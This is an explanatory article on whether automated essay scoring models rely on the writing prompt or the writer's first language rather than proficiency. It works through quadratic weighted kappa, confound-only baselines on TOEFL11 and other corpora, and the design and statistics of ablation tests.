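# Do automated essay scoring models measure language proficiency, or the prompt and the writer's first language? What ablation tests show

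## What an essay scoring model learns to predict

Automated essay scoring (AES) uses a computer to predict the score that trained human raters would give an essay. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as imitating groups of expert raters, so that a test provider gets valid and reliable scores at lower cost. Much of the use of AES is in second-language tests, where the essay is evidence of how well the writer knows that language.

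Building a scorer starts with essays that people have already scored. Each essay answers a writing prompt, the question or task that the test sets. Raters compare the essay with a rubric, which describes the writing expected at each score level, and give it a number. In the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, at least two raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 in the years that Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, examines. The test's owner, ETS, averaged scores that lay within a point of each other and called in a third rater for larger gaps. Developers then fit a model to such data: they adjust its internal numbers until its predictions come close to the human scores. With essays $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and human scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$, a typical procedure looks for the function $f$ that makes

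$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible. Proficiency appears nowhere in that sum. The target is the number that the raters wrote down, and anything in the data that helps to predict the number lowers the error.

A test's construct is the ability it sets out to measure, here proficiency in writing a second language. A confound is a variable that correlates with the score but isn't part of the construct. The two that matter most in essay scoring are the writing prompt and the writer's first language (L1). One prompt may happen to go to stronger candidates, and speakers of one language may, on average, arrive at the test with better English than speakers of another. The prompt or L1 then predicts scores fairly well across a group, but it is not evidence of how well a particular person wrote.

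Answering the prompt is usually part of what a writing test measures. In PTE Academic, for example, an essay on a completely different topic earns no points, according to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. Relevance to the prompt is therefore part of the construct, but which prompt the writer happened to receive is not.

### Where machines score writing for study and work

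AI scores every answer on the Duolingo English Test, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026), and universities use the results in admissions. ETS's own AI engine scores the writing section of the TOEFL iBT, a test that over 13,000 institutions accept, according to Agrawal's *TOEFL iBT Updates Coming January 2026*. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) says that human ratings are used to train the engine and provide oversight. But Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* says that human raters and an AI engine evaluate the responses together, so it is unclear how often a person reads an essay.

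Visas depend on these scores too. UK Visas and Immigration asks applicants on the Student and Skilled Worker routes for a test that includes writing (*Prove your English language abilities with a secure English language test (SELT)*, 2020, last updated June 2026). The approved tests include a version of PTE Academic, which Pearson scores using both automated scoring and human assessment. The essay makes up about 31% of the writing score. Settlement and citizenship require only speaking and listening, so in the UK essay scoring models affect people who come to study or work more than people applying to stay permanently.

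Automated marking has already gone wrong on a large scale in IELTS, another test that universities use for admissions. Times Higher Education's *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures* (2026) reports that the regulator Ofqual fined Cambridge English after software mismarked 93,865 responses between August 2023 and September 2025. The errors were in the listening and reading parts, not the essays. IELTS warns that inaccurate machine scores can have serious consequences in admissions, and prefers to combine automation with a high degree of human control.

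*Fairness in the Age of Automation*, a University of Gothenburg dissertation by Muñoz Sánchez with a defence date of 6 November 2026, examines models that place essays on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale of language levels from A1 to C2. Most of the essays were by learners of Swedish, with some by learners of English and French. The systems appear to rely on characteristics of learner language rather than on irrelevant ones, but the underlying models perform far below what a high-stakes test would need. Proof of language skill can determine whether someone may study, work or live in another country, according to the university's summary, *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* The dissertation's bias experiments looked at names in the essays, as cues to ethnicity or gender, so the influence of the prompt and the writer's first language remains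 largely open.

### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest design measures properties of the text and passes the measurements, called features, to a simple statistical model. Wilkens and colleagues list features of length, syntax, vocabulary, readability, discourse and grammatical error among those that researchers have tried. A regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots + b_m x_m$$

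where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score, each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ a weight that the fitting procedure chooses. A classifier does a similar job when the output is a level, such as B1, rather than a number. ETS's e-rater, which its developers first built for the GMAT business school test, works from extracted features, and the approach is still current: *A Dual-Model Framework for Writing Assessment* (2025) uses linguistic features to predict writing proficiency in 5,638 school essays.

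The developer of a feature-based scorer chooses every input. These can include the prompt and the writer's first language, for instance as a variable that equals 1 for native Korean speakers and 0 for everyone else. The weight on that variable is the number of points the model adds or subtracts when the writer is a native Korean speaker, other features being equal. Without such variables, both prompt and first language can still affect the score through the text. A writer's first language influences error patterns and word choice, which the features count. Some features also compare the essay with the wording of the task, so they depend on the prompt by design.

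A fine-tuned language model needs no list of features. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on scored essays. Gayed did this with Gemma-3-27B, Google's open-weight model, using 480 TOEFL essays on two prompts. Each training example contained the rubric, the essay topic and the essay, and the model learned to output only the score, for example 3.5. Here the prompt is an explicit input, and L1 enters only through the essay text. Other fine-tuned scorers receive only the essay, so both enter through its text. Many developers also train a separate model for each prompt, so the prompt enters through the choice of model even if no input mentions it. Wilkens and colleagues consider this practice impractical for language tests because prompts change so often.

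Commercial scorers are harder to classify. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) cites the Duolingo English Test as an example of operational scoring with fine-tuned language models. Duolingo's guide for teachers describes a system that analyses many language features, including how well the response fits the prompt. The two descriptions are compatible, but they don't specify exactly what the model receives as input.

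The newest option is a general language model that has not been trained on the test's scored essays. The user gives the model the rubric, some context about the task, and the essay, and asks for a grade. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) applied this to Estonian ninth-grade exams, submitting each essay nine times, once for each rubric category. The context usually includes the essay prompt, but the writer's first language can affect the grade only through the text unless the user states it. The model cannot have learned a link between prompt and score from the test's scored essays, though it may bring associations from its original training text. Early results were weak. Gayed recounts a 2023 experiment in which Mizumoto and Eguchi had GPT-3 score 12,100 TOEFL essays and found an agreement of only 0.388 with the official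 levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-3 is several generations old, so this figure is a poor guide to how well current models score essays.

### Measuring agreement with quadratic weighted kappa

That 0.388 is a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual yardstick in AES. QWK measures agreement between two sets of ordered scores, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For a scale with $K$ levels,

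$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human scored at level $i$ and the machine at level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected in that cell if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It equals the total for row $i$ times the total for column $j$, divided by the number of essays. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

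Take thirty invented essays on a three-level scale:

| | Machine: low | Machine: medium | Machine: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: low | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Human: medium | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Human: high | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The divisor $(K-1)^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and we can weight disagreements by squared distance alone. Eight essays are off by one level, so the observed disagreement is $8 \times 1 = 8$. The expected count in each cell is $10 \times 10 / 30 = 3.33$. Four cells are one level off the diagonal and two are two levels off, so the expected disagreement is $4 \times 3.33 \times 1 + 2 \times 3.33 \times 4 = 40$. QWK is therefore $1 - 8/40 = 0.80$.

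Squaring makes large errors count much more than small ones. Suppose another machine scores 26 of the 30 essays exactly right, against 22 in the table, but rates two low essays high and two high essays low. Its row and column totals are the same, but its observed disagreement is $4 \times 4 = 16$, and its QWK is only 0.60.

Agreement of 0.80 between machine and human scores is good by the field's conventions. Wilkens and colleagues draw on a 2012 framework by Williamson and others, which sets a minimum of 0.70. At about that level, the machine accounts for half the variance in the human scores. The framework also requires machine–human agreement to be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. On ASAP, the English dataset that most AES studies use, the best results that Wilkens and colleagues cite are only slightly above 0.80.

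### What agreement leaves open

The thirty essays answer three prompts, ten essays each. Prompt A came from a beginners' course, prompt B from an intermediate one and prompt C from an advanced one. The machine processed none of the essays' text. It rated every essay on prompt A low, every essay on B medium and every essay on C high, and still reached a QWK of 0.80.

Within any single prompt, the machine cannot distinguish stronger writers from weaker ones. It gives all ten the same level, including a beginner who writes unusually well, so QWK on those ten essays is exactly 0. The numbers would be the same if the three groups of essays came from speakers of three different languages and the machine used only the L1.

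This machine takes a shortcut by using a confound in place of evidence of proficiency. The invented case is extreme. A real scorer is more likely to get some of its accuracy from the quality of the writing and some from which groups of writers usually score well. It may not need a label for the confound, since it can use text that stands in for it, such as the vocabulary of a topic. Testing on new essays from the same three courses does not expose the shortcut, because prompt and score are linked in those essays too.

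Test providers nevertheless rely heavily on agreement. Duolingo reports that its AI agrees with human raters about 85% of the time, about as often as two humans agree, and concludes that "it's just as reliable". Pearson reports a correlation of 0.88 between human and machine writing scores, and its *How do you know PTE Academic’s computer marking works?* presents high correlation as the condition for letting the computer mark at all. A useful scorer has to agree with the raters, but agreement doesn't show how the machine arrives at its scores. Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system*, are more cautious about their own company's scorer and treat their first round of evidence as groundwork for later studies of precision and fairness.

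Gayed's results show that an overall measure such as QWK can hide differences in how a model scores groups of writers. On TOEFL11, a public corpus of TOEFL essays by speakers of eleven languages, the fine-tuned model reached a QWK of 0.702 and placed 99.98% of essays within one band of the official result. (There are only three bands, so an essay falls outside that margin only if the model confuses low with high.) But among essays in the same official band, the model consistently scored those by speakers of European languages higher than those by speakers of East Asian languages. That pattern alone doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because each band is wide and the groups may differ within it.

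QWK depends only on the scores a machine outputs, so two machines with the same outputs get the same value even if they compute them differently. Telling them apart requires changing their inputs. An ablation test does this by removing an input, retraining the model without it and measuring how performance changes. Without the prompt label, the invented machine cannot distinguish one essay from another, so its QWK drops from 0.80 to 0. Removing the label would hardly affect a model that judged the writing, but it would also hardly affect a model that could work out the prompt from the words of the essay.

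## Checking how prompt and first language are tied to scores in the data

An ablation test can only expose a shortcut that exists in the data. If scores had the same distribution for every prompt, knowing the prompt would not help a model predict them, and removing the prompt label would have no effect. So before training a scoring model, it makes sense to measure how well each confound predicts the score by itself. The confound-only baseline is the performance of a model given only the prompt or first-language (L1) label and none of the essay.

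A table of counts is enough to work it out. For L1, sort the essays by the writer's language, guess the most common score in each group, and count how often the guess is right. If $n_{gk}$ is the number of essays by group $g$ at score level $k$, and $N$ is the total, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_g \max_k\, n_{gk}$$

For a scorer that outputs numbers, guess each group's average score instead. The correlation between those guesses and the actual scores is

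$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, $\bar y_g$ its average score and $\bar y$ the average over all essays. The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. The same two formulas work for prompts.

### The TOEFL11 corpus

Gayed tested a fine-tuned model on the TOEFL11 corpus, which suits this check because it records the prompt, the writer's first language and a score for every essay. It holds 12,100 essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by speakers of each of eleven languages. Each of its eight prompts is a statement for the writer to agree or disagree with, such as that young people enjoy life more than older people do. The public release groups the scores into low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5) bands.

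Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues (2013), in *TOEFL11*, explain that they built the corpus mainly for native language identification, the task of guessing a writer's L1 from the text. An older corpus had a flaw for that purpose. Its topics differed between L1 groups, so a program could guess the language by recognising the topic. They therefore spread the prompts as evenly as they could across the languages. They considered evening out the scores as well and decided against it, since differences in essay quality are also a real characteristic of the groups. That was a reasonable choice for their task, but it leaves L1 strongly related to the score:

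| First language | Low | Medium | High | Share high | Best guess from L1 | Best guess if bands were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15 | 412 | 673 | 61.2% | high | high |
| Hindi | 29 | 429 | 642 | 58.4% | high | high |
| French | 63 | 577 | 460 | 41.8% | medium | high |
| Spanish | 79 | 563 | 458 | 41.6% | medium | high |
| Turkish | 90 | 616 | 394 | 35.8% | medium | medium |
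| Telugu | 94 | 659 | 347 | 31.5% | medium | medium |
| Italian | 164 | 623 | 313 | 28.5% | medium | low |
| Chinese | 98 | 727 | 275 | 25.0% | medium | medium |
| Korean | 169 | 678 | 253 | 23.0% | medium | low |
| Arabic | 296 | 605 | 199 | 18.1% | medium | low |
| Japanese | 233 | 679 | 188 | 17.1% | medium | low |
| All | 1,330 | 6,568 | 4,202 | 34.7% | | |

The table describes the people who took the TOEFL in those two years and agreed to let researchers use their essays, so it doesn't show how well German or Japanese speakers in general write English.

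### What the first-language label predicts by itself

Blanchard and colleagues published the counts but no baselines, so the figures here are new calculations from their table. Guessing "medium" for every essay is right for 6,568 of the 12,100, or 54.3%. Guessing the most common band for each L1 changes the guess only for German and Hindi, where that band is "high". This gets 261 more German essays and 213 more Hindi essays right, which raises the total to 7,042, or 58.2%.

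Accuracy improved by only 3.9 points, whereas Gayed's model, which had the whole essay, put 77.8% of the same essays in the right band. However, accuracy misses differences between groups unless they change a group's most common band. Arabic speakers received a low rating ten times as often as Hindi speakers. Arabic and Chinese speakers also differ a lot at the bottom of the scale, but the guess for both is "medium".

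If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the average score for each L1 runs from 1.91 for Arabic to 2.60 for German. The correlation between these averages and the essays' actual bands is 0.33, so L1 accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. Guessing the band from L1 alone gives a QWK of 0.22, compared with 0 for always guessing "medium". The L1-only QWK is more than half of the 0.388 that GPT-3 reached on this corpus when given the essays.

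None of this means that a trained scorer uses L1. A model that judged English perfectly would also give German speakers higher scores on average, because the raters did. The baseline measures how much a model could gain from the label alone. A model that already has good evidence of proficiency could gain much less from it.

### Why balancing the bands makes first language look more useful

Researchers often don't train on the full corpus, because more than half of the essays are rated medium and a model can do fairly well by mostly predicting that band. Vajjala (2016), in *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays*, found this in early experiments and then used a sample with 1,069 essays from each band.

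The L1-only baseline changes a great deal when the three score bands have equal weight. If each band makes up a third of the corpus by weight, a low essay counts about 3.03 times, a medium essay 0.61 times and a high essay 0.96 times. The 296 low, 605 medium and 199 high essays by Arabic speakers then become the equivalent of 898, 372 and 191. This raises the share of low essays in the Arabic group from 27% to 61%, so the best guess for that group switches from "medium" to "low".

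Similar switches happen for Italian, Japanese and Korean, while French and Spanish go to "high". Accuracy from L1 alone is now 49.5%, against 33.3% for a guess that ignores L1. The advantage has grown from 3.9 points to about 16. The correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.42, and QWK from 0.22 to 0.38. (The weakest sets of text features in Vajjala's experiments, with prompt and L1 added, reached about 49% and a correlation of 0.40, so the reweighted baseline seems about right.)

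Reweighting leaves the essays and their ratings unchanged. Arabic speakers still wrote 22% of the low essays, 9% of the medium ones and 5% of the high ones. But the medium band is no longer larger than the others, so "medium" is no longer a safe guess for nearly everyone. With the bands equal, even a modest surplus of low essays in one group is enough to make "low" the best guess for that group. Neither baseline is the true one. An analyst should calculate the baseline on the same essays, and with the same weights, used to test the scorer, because a result on balanced data can't be meaningfully compared with 58.2%.

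Balancing the score bands alone therefore strengthens the link between first language (L1) and score, which is the shortcut an ablation test is meant to detect. Removing that link requires equal bands within each L1, which means discarding many essays. *Lexical Bundle Frequency as a Construct-Relevant Candidate Feature in Automated Scoring* (2025) balanced TOEFL11 by language and band together, matching the number of words in each combination to the smallest one, low-band essays by French speakers. It excluded German and Hindi, the two languages most strongly linked to high scores, because they had too few low-band essays. This left 1,225 essays, about a tenth of the corpus.

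### Prompts in TOEFL11, and whether they are equally hard for everyone

The prompt-only baseline requires the number of essays in each score band for each prompt. Blanchard and colleagues don't give these numbers, so an analyst has to count them from the essay records. They do give the number of essays by language and prompt, which varies more than the overall design suggests. Most combinations have between 130 and 170 essays, but the prompt on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide has only 960 in all, including 12 by Italian speakers, 28 by German speakers and 53 by Hindi speakers.

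That gap can make a prompt appear to affect scores when it doesn't. Based on the two published tables combined, if the band depended only on L1, about 30% of the tour-guide essays would be high, compared with 34% to 36% on each of the other seven prompts. The tour-guide prompt would look slightly harder only because fewer German and Hindi speakers answered it. Comparing prompts within each L1 avoids this problem, although a comparison based on 12 Italian essays won't be very reliable.

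If a prompt were harder for speakers of some languages than for others, neither label would capture the whole effect, and the baseline would need a separate guess for every combination of prompt and L1 (88 in TOEFL11). Lee, Breland and Muraki (2004), in *Comparability of TOEFL-CBT Writing Prompts for Different Native Language Groups*, looked for such prompts in an earlier, computer-based version of the TOEFL. They compared East Asian examinees (speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean) with European ones (speakers of German, French and Spanish) on 81 prompts. Comparing raw essay scores would have mixed up the prompt's difficulty with the groups' English proficiency, so they matched examinees on the sum of their reading, listening and grammar scores.

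The method is a logistic regression in three steps. In its usual form, with $A$ for ability and $G$ for language group, the full model of an essay score $Y$ is

$$\log\frac{P(Y \ge k)}{P(Y < k)} = \alpha_k + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (A \times G)$$

The first step includes only ability. The second adds the group, to test whether examinees from one group score higher than equally able examinees from the other. The third adds the product of ability and group, to test whether the size of that gap depends on ability.

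About a third of the prompts showed a statistically significant group effect, far more than the four or so expected by chance at the 5% level, but all of these effects were too small to matter by the study's criteria. The conference version, *Comparability of TOEFL CBT Essay Prompts for Different Native Language Groups* (Lee, Breland and Muraki, 2002), reports a total of 262,034 essays, or over 3,200 per prompt. With that many essays, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

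This is good news for anyone using TOEFL data, but the study covers prompts from 1998 to 2000 rather than the eight in TOEFL11, and only six of TOEFL11's eleven languages. It also leaves open whether some prompts are harder for everybody, the effect a prompt-only baseline picks up.

### Corpora where the link is stronger or harder to measure

The First Certificate in English (FCE) dataset comes from an upper-intermediate Cambridge exam. Yannakoudakis, Briscoe and Medlock (2011) released it in *A New Dataset and Method for Automatically Grading ESOL Texts*, with 1,141 scripts from 2000 for training and 97 from 2001 for testing. Each script answers two tasks, which may call for a letter, a report, an article, a composition or a short story. A prompt effect in FCE can be a genre effect, because a story and a report need different grammar and vocabulary. The two years share no prompts, so a model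 that had learned the average score for each prompt in 2000 could not use those averages on the standard test set.

L1 is a problem in FCE for another reason. Vajjala points out that the candidates have many different first languages and that most of these languages have too few scripts for a model to learn from. Small groups also make the baseline look more accurate than it is. If a language has only one script, the average for that language is the script's own score, so the prediction is perfect. More generally, if $N$ scripts are divided into $k$ groups that have no real relation to the score, the group averages will still account for about $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variation in the scores used to calculate them. With twenty languages and 1,141 scripts, this alone produces a correlation of about 0.13, compared with 0.03 in TOEFL11. For a corpus like FCE, the averages should be calculated on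 one set of scripts and tested on another.

Anyone calculating an FCE baseline should also note which release they use. Cambridge University Press and Cambridge Assessment's *CLC FCE Dataset, version 1.1*, published in May 2026, fills in missing scores and corrects wrong ones, so results from it won't exactly match those in older papers.

EFCAMDAT is far larger, with 1,180,310 texts by 174,743 learners at an online English school. It is also close to the worst case for a prompt confound. According to the University of Cambridge's *EFCAMDAT Corpus*, the course has 16 levels of eight lessons each, and learners do a writing task at the end of every lesson. A scorer trained to predict the course level can therefore do so by recognising the task. Unless a task recurs at another level, the prompt-only baseline is 100%, and restricting the test to one task leaves nothing to predict because everyone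 who wrote on it was at the same level. The level also records where the placement test or the learner's progress through the course put them, rather than a rating of the text.

The L1 labels in EFCAMDAT are approximate too. *Further details of EFCAMDAT* notes that researchers infer each learner's first language from nationality and country of residence. In the version it describes, Brazilian learners wrote 40% of the texts and Chinese learners 14%, and 53% of the writing came from the three lowest levels. EFCAMDAT is valuable for studying learner language, but it can't show whether a scorer has learned proficiency or the task.

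### How pooling prompts inflates agreement

The ASAP dataset doesn't record writers' first language, so it can't show whether first language is tied to scores. Its essays come from American middle and secondary schools. It does clearly illustrate a prompt confound that comes from the scoring scale. Li and Ng (2024), in *Conundrums in Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring*, count 12,978 essays on eight prompts. Two prompts are persuasive, two are narrative and four are about a text that the students had read. The prompts have different rubrics and score ranges. For example, one is scored from 0 to 3 and another from 1 to 6, so a 3 is the top score on the first but a middling one on the second.

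Take eight invented essays, four on a prompt with each of those ranges:

| | Human scores | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt X (0 to 3) | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Prompt Y (1 to 6) | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |

Within each prompt, the machine's scores are unrelated to the human scores. Two of the four essays are off by one point, so the observed disagreement is 2. The disagreement expected by chance is also 2, so QWK is $1 - 2/2 = 0$.

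When all eight essays are pooled, the observed disagreement is $2 + 2 = 4$. The chance calculation now pairs human scores on X with machine scores on Y, which differ by up to four points, so expected disagreement rises to 40 and QWK is $1 - 4/40 = 0.90$. The machine gets this excellent result by matching each prompt to its scale.

Converting both scales to run from 0 to 1 removes only part of the inflation. The human scores on X become 0.33 and 0.67, and those on Y become 0.6 and 0.8. Essays on Y still score higher on average, and the pooled QWK is 0.35 when it should be 0. It is safer to calculate QWK for each prompt separately and then average the results, as Li and Ng do.

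The same check is possible on TOEFL11, where all prompts share one scale. Gayed reports a pooled QWK of 0.702, and the average of the eight separate prompt values is 0.700. Pooling the prompts therefore barely raises QWK, which suggests that average scores differ little between prompts. The average of the eleven separate L1 values is lower, at 0.656, about 0.05 below the pooled figure. Real differences in English between the L1 groups would also produce that gap, so it doesn't prove that the model uses first language as a shortcut. But the pooled figure does overstate how well the model ranks writers who share a first language.

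## How to run an ablation test and what a change in accuracy means

A confound-only baseline shows how well a prompt or first-language (L1) label predicts scores by itself. A real scorer also uses the essay, so the label may add little to its accuracy. To find out, an analyst trains the scorer again without the label and compares the accuracy of the two versions on the same essays.

### The versions to train

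A complete test needs five versions of one scorer that differ only in their inputs:

| Version | Essay text | Prompt | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | yes |
| Without prompt | yes | no | yes |
| Without L1 | yes | yes | no |
| Text only | yes | no | no |
| Confounds only | no | yes | yes |

The difference in accuracy between the full version and the version without L1 shows what L1 adds to the text and the prompt. The text-only version is necessary because the two labels can carry overlapping information. If speakers of different languages tended to answer different prompts, a model could infer much of the L1 from the prompt label. Removing either label alone might then leave accuracy unchanged, while removing both might lower it a lot. If a scorer with the text is barely more accurate than the labels-only version, the writing contributes little to its scores.

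In a feature-based scorer, the prompt or first-language label is a set of columns, one for each prompt or language, and the analyst removes it by deleting those columns. In a fine-tuned language model, the label may be a line above the essay that gives the writer's language, which the analyst has to delete from every training and test example. The prompt is harder to remove completely because it can also enter through the task wording in the model's input, through features that compare the essay with the task, or through training a separate model for each prompt. In the last case, the analyst removes it by training one model on all prompts together. Features that compare the essay with the task also measure relevance, so the test is worth running both with and without them.

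Many scoring models never receive the writer's first language as an input. The analyst can then reverse the test by training a version that does receive it and checking whether accuracy rises.

All versions should use the same training essays and the same test essays, so that differences in accuracy don't come from one version having an easier test set. If some people wrote several essays, all the essays by one person should go in either the training set or the test set. Training settings can also affect the comparison. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, chose settings once, with all inputs present, and reused them whenever they removed one. This saves a lot of computing, but they point out that settings that suit the full model may not suit a smaller one. If the version without L1 is badly tuned, it will perform worse for reasons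 unrelated to L1. With only five versions, it is usually practical to tune each one separately.

### Whether the difference is larger than chance

Suppose the full version puts 730 of 1,000 test essays in the right band and the version without L1 puts 715, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If we treat the two as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.4 to 5.4 points, so removing L1 seems to have had no detectable effect.

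But the two versions scored the same essays, and they mostly succeed and fail on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item. If $d_i$ is the full version's result on essay $i$ minus the other version's result, and $\bar d$ is the average of these differences over $n$ essays, then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

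If only the full version was right on 30 essays, only the other version was right on 15, and the two had the same result on the remaining 955, the standard error is now 0.67 points and the interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The accuracies haven't changed, but the paired comparison shows a difference that the unpaired one did not.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) has no value for a single essay, so a standard error formula that needs a value for each essay doesn't apply. A paired bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the QWK difference instead. The analyst draws 1,000 essays at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculates both versions' QWK on that sample and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. When the test set has several essays per person, the analyst should draw people rather than essays. Ignoring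 such groups can make a result look much more certain than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored the grouping.

Training is partly random because a fine-tuned language model sees its examples in random order. The accuracy of two runs of the same version can differ by more than the effect of removing a label. Training each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's predictions from the noise due to the choice of test items. Repeated runs on the same essays can reveal only the first kind, so the spread between runs does not capture all the uncertainty.

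With a small corpus, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the essays into, say, ten parts, then test on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Any two training sets share most of their essays, and the usual confidence intervals don't account for this. *Cross-validation* (2021) describes cases where these intervals miss the true value two or three times as often as they should, and proposes a nested version that corrects the problem. Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, derive intervals and tests for comparing two training procedures with cross-validation, provided that small changes in the training data don't change the models much.

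A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. To claim that a label makes no practical difference, an analyst has to rule out every difference big enough to matter. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of two image classifiers for gastrointestinal disease, fixes a margin in advance and accepts the classifiers as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the paired difference lies inside it. If the margin is one point and the observed drop is 0.2 points, the standard error of 0.67 from above gives an interval from −0.9 to 1.3. That extends past the margin, so the analyst can't call the versions equivalent. Ten times as many essays would shrink the interval to about −0.15 to 0.55, which lies inside the margin.

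Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) explain in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* that ordinary confidence intervals for a difference in accuracy become unreliable when the true difference is exactly zero, which is the case that matters most here. They avoid this by evaluating the two versions of the model on separate parts of the data, which gives up the precision gained from pairing. They also suggest testing whether the difference exceeds some minimum meaningful size, instead of whether it exceeds zero.

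### What the difference measures

Williamson and colleagues define the importance of an input as the predictive performance lost by excluding it. Let $X$ stand for the essay text and any other inputs that remain, and $C$ for the confound under test. With $V$ for the best performance that any model can reach with the given inputs, the importance of $C$ is

$$V(X, C) - V(X)$$

The performance measure can be accuracy, the share of variance explained, or several others. In terms of information theory, the corresponding quantity is

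$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $Y$ is the human score and $H$ is the uncertainty about it that remains once the other inputs are known. An ablation test estimates the information that the confound adds about the score once the model has everything else.

The confound-only baseline measures what Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call an input's marginal importance, its value by itself. They call the value it adds to the other inputs its conditional importance. An input can have large marginal importance and no conditional importance. For example, L1 alone accounts for about 11% of the variation in TOEFL11 scores, but adding the L1 label would improve nothing if the text already contained all the information L1 gives about the score.

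In principle, neither quantity can be negative, because the best possible model can ignore an input that doesn't help. But real models are imperfect, and removing a label sometimes raises accuracy slightly. This is usually noise or a sign that the full model overfitted to the label.

The result also depends on the type of model. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which in theory contains as much information about its topic as the plain text but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore measures the information that a chosen family of models can use. In the formula above, $H$ becomes the lowest average error that any model in the family can reach, measured by the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The same label on the same essays can therefore help one scorer and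 not another. A regression that sees only essay length may benefit from knowing the writer's L1, while a fine-tuned language model may already have inferred it from the text.

Accuracy changes only when a prediction moves from one band to another, so a label can shift many predictions without affecting accuracy. Squared error on the unrounded predictions detects smaller changes and is worth reporting alongside accuracy and QWK.

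### A toy model in which first language has no effect of its own

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that raters favoured one language group, or that L1 affects scores in a way that proficiency doesn't explain. An invented example shows why.

There are two L1 groups of equal size. Proficiency averages 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, with a variance of 1 within each group. The human score exactly equals proficiency, so writers with the same proficiency get the same score whatever their L1. Instead of proficiency, the scoring model has one text measure, $T$, which equals proficiency plus random error. The error has variance $v$ and is unrelated to L1.

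Total variance in the scores is 1.25, made up of 1 within the groups and 0.25 between them. L1 alone therefore explains 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A linear regression on the text measure alone explains

$$R^2_{\text{text}} = \frac{1.25}{1.25+v}$$

When the regression also has L1, it predicts

$$\hat y = m_g + \frac{T-m_g}{1+v}$$

where $m_g$ is the average of the writer's group. This leaves an error variance of $v/(1+v)$, so the share explained is

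$$R^2_{\text{text + L1}} = 1-\frac{v}{1.25\,(1+v)}$$

The results for three levels of error are:

| Error variance of the text measure | Explained without L1 | Explained with L1 | Gain from L1 | Gap between groups for the same text measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.467 | 0.082 | 0.67 |

The raters and writers are the same in every row, and the gain from L1 grows because the text measure gets worse. When the text features measure each writer's proficiency almost exactly, the average for the writer's L1 group adds almost nothing. As the measure gets worse, the model predicts more accurately by moving its estimates towards that average. A drop in accuracy after removing L1 can therefore result from weak text features alone.

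Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same problem in psychology and other fields. In their example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the link between them. But when the only available measure of heat is people's ratings of how hot it feels, ice cream sales still seem to predict deaths. In a simulation of 120 days with fairly unreliable ratings, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.33 after controlling for the ratings, and to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. The false link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. In essay scoring, proficiency corresponds to temperature, the text features to the ratings, and L1 to ice cream sales.

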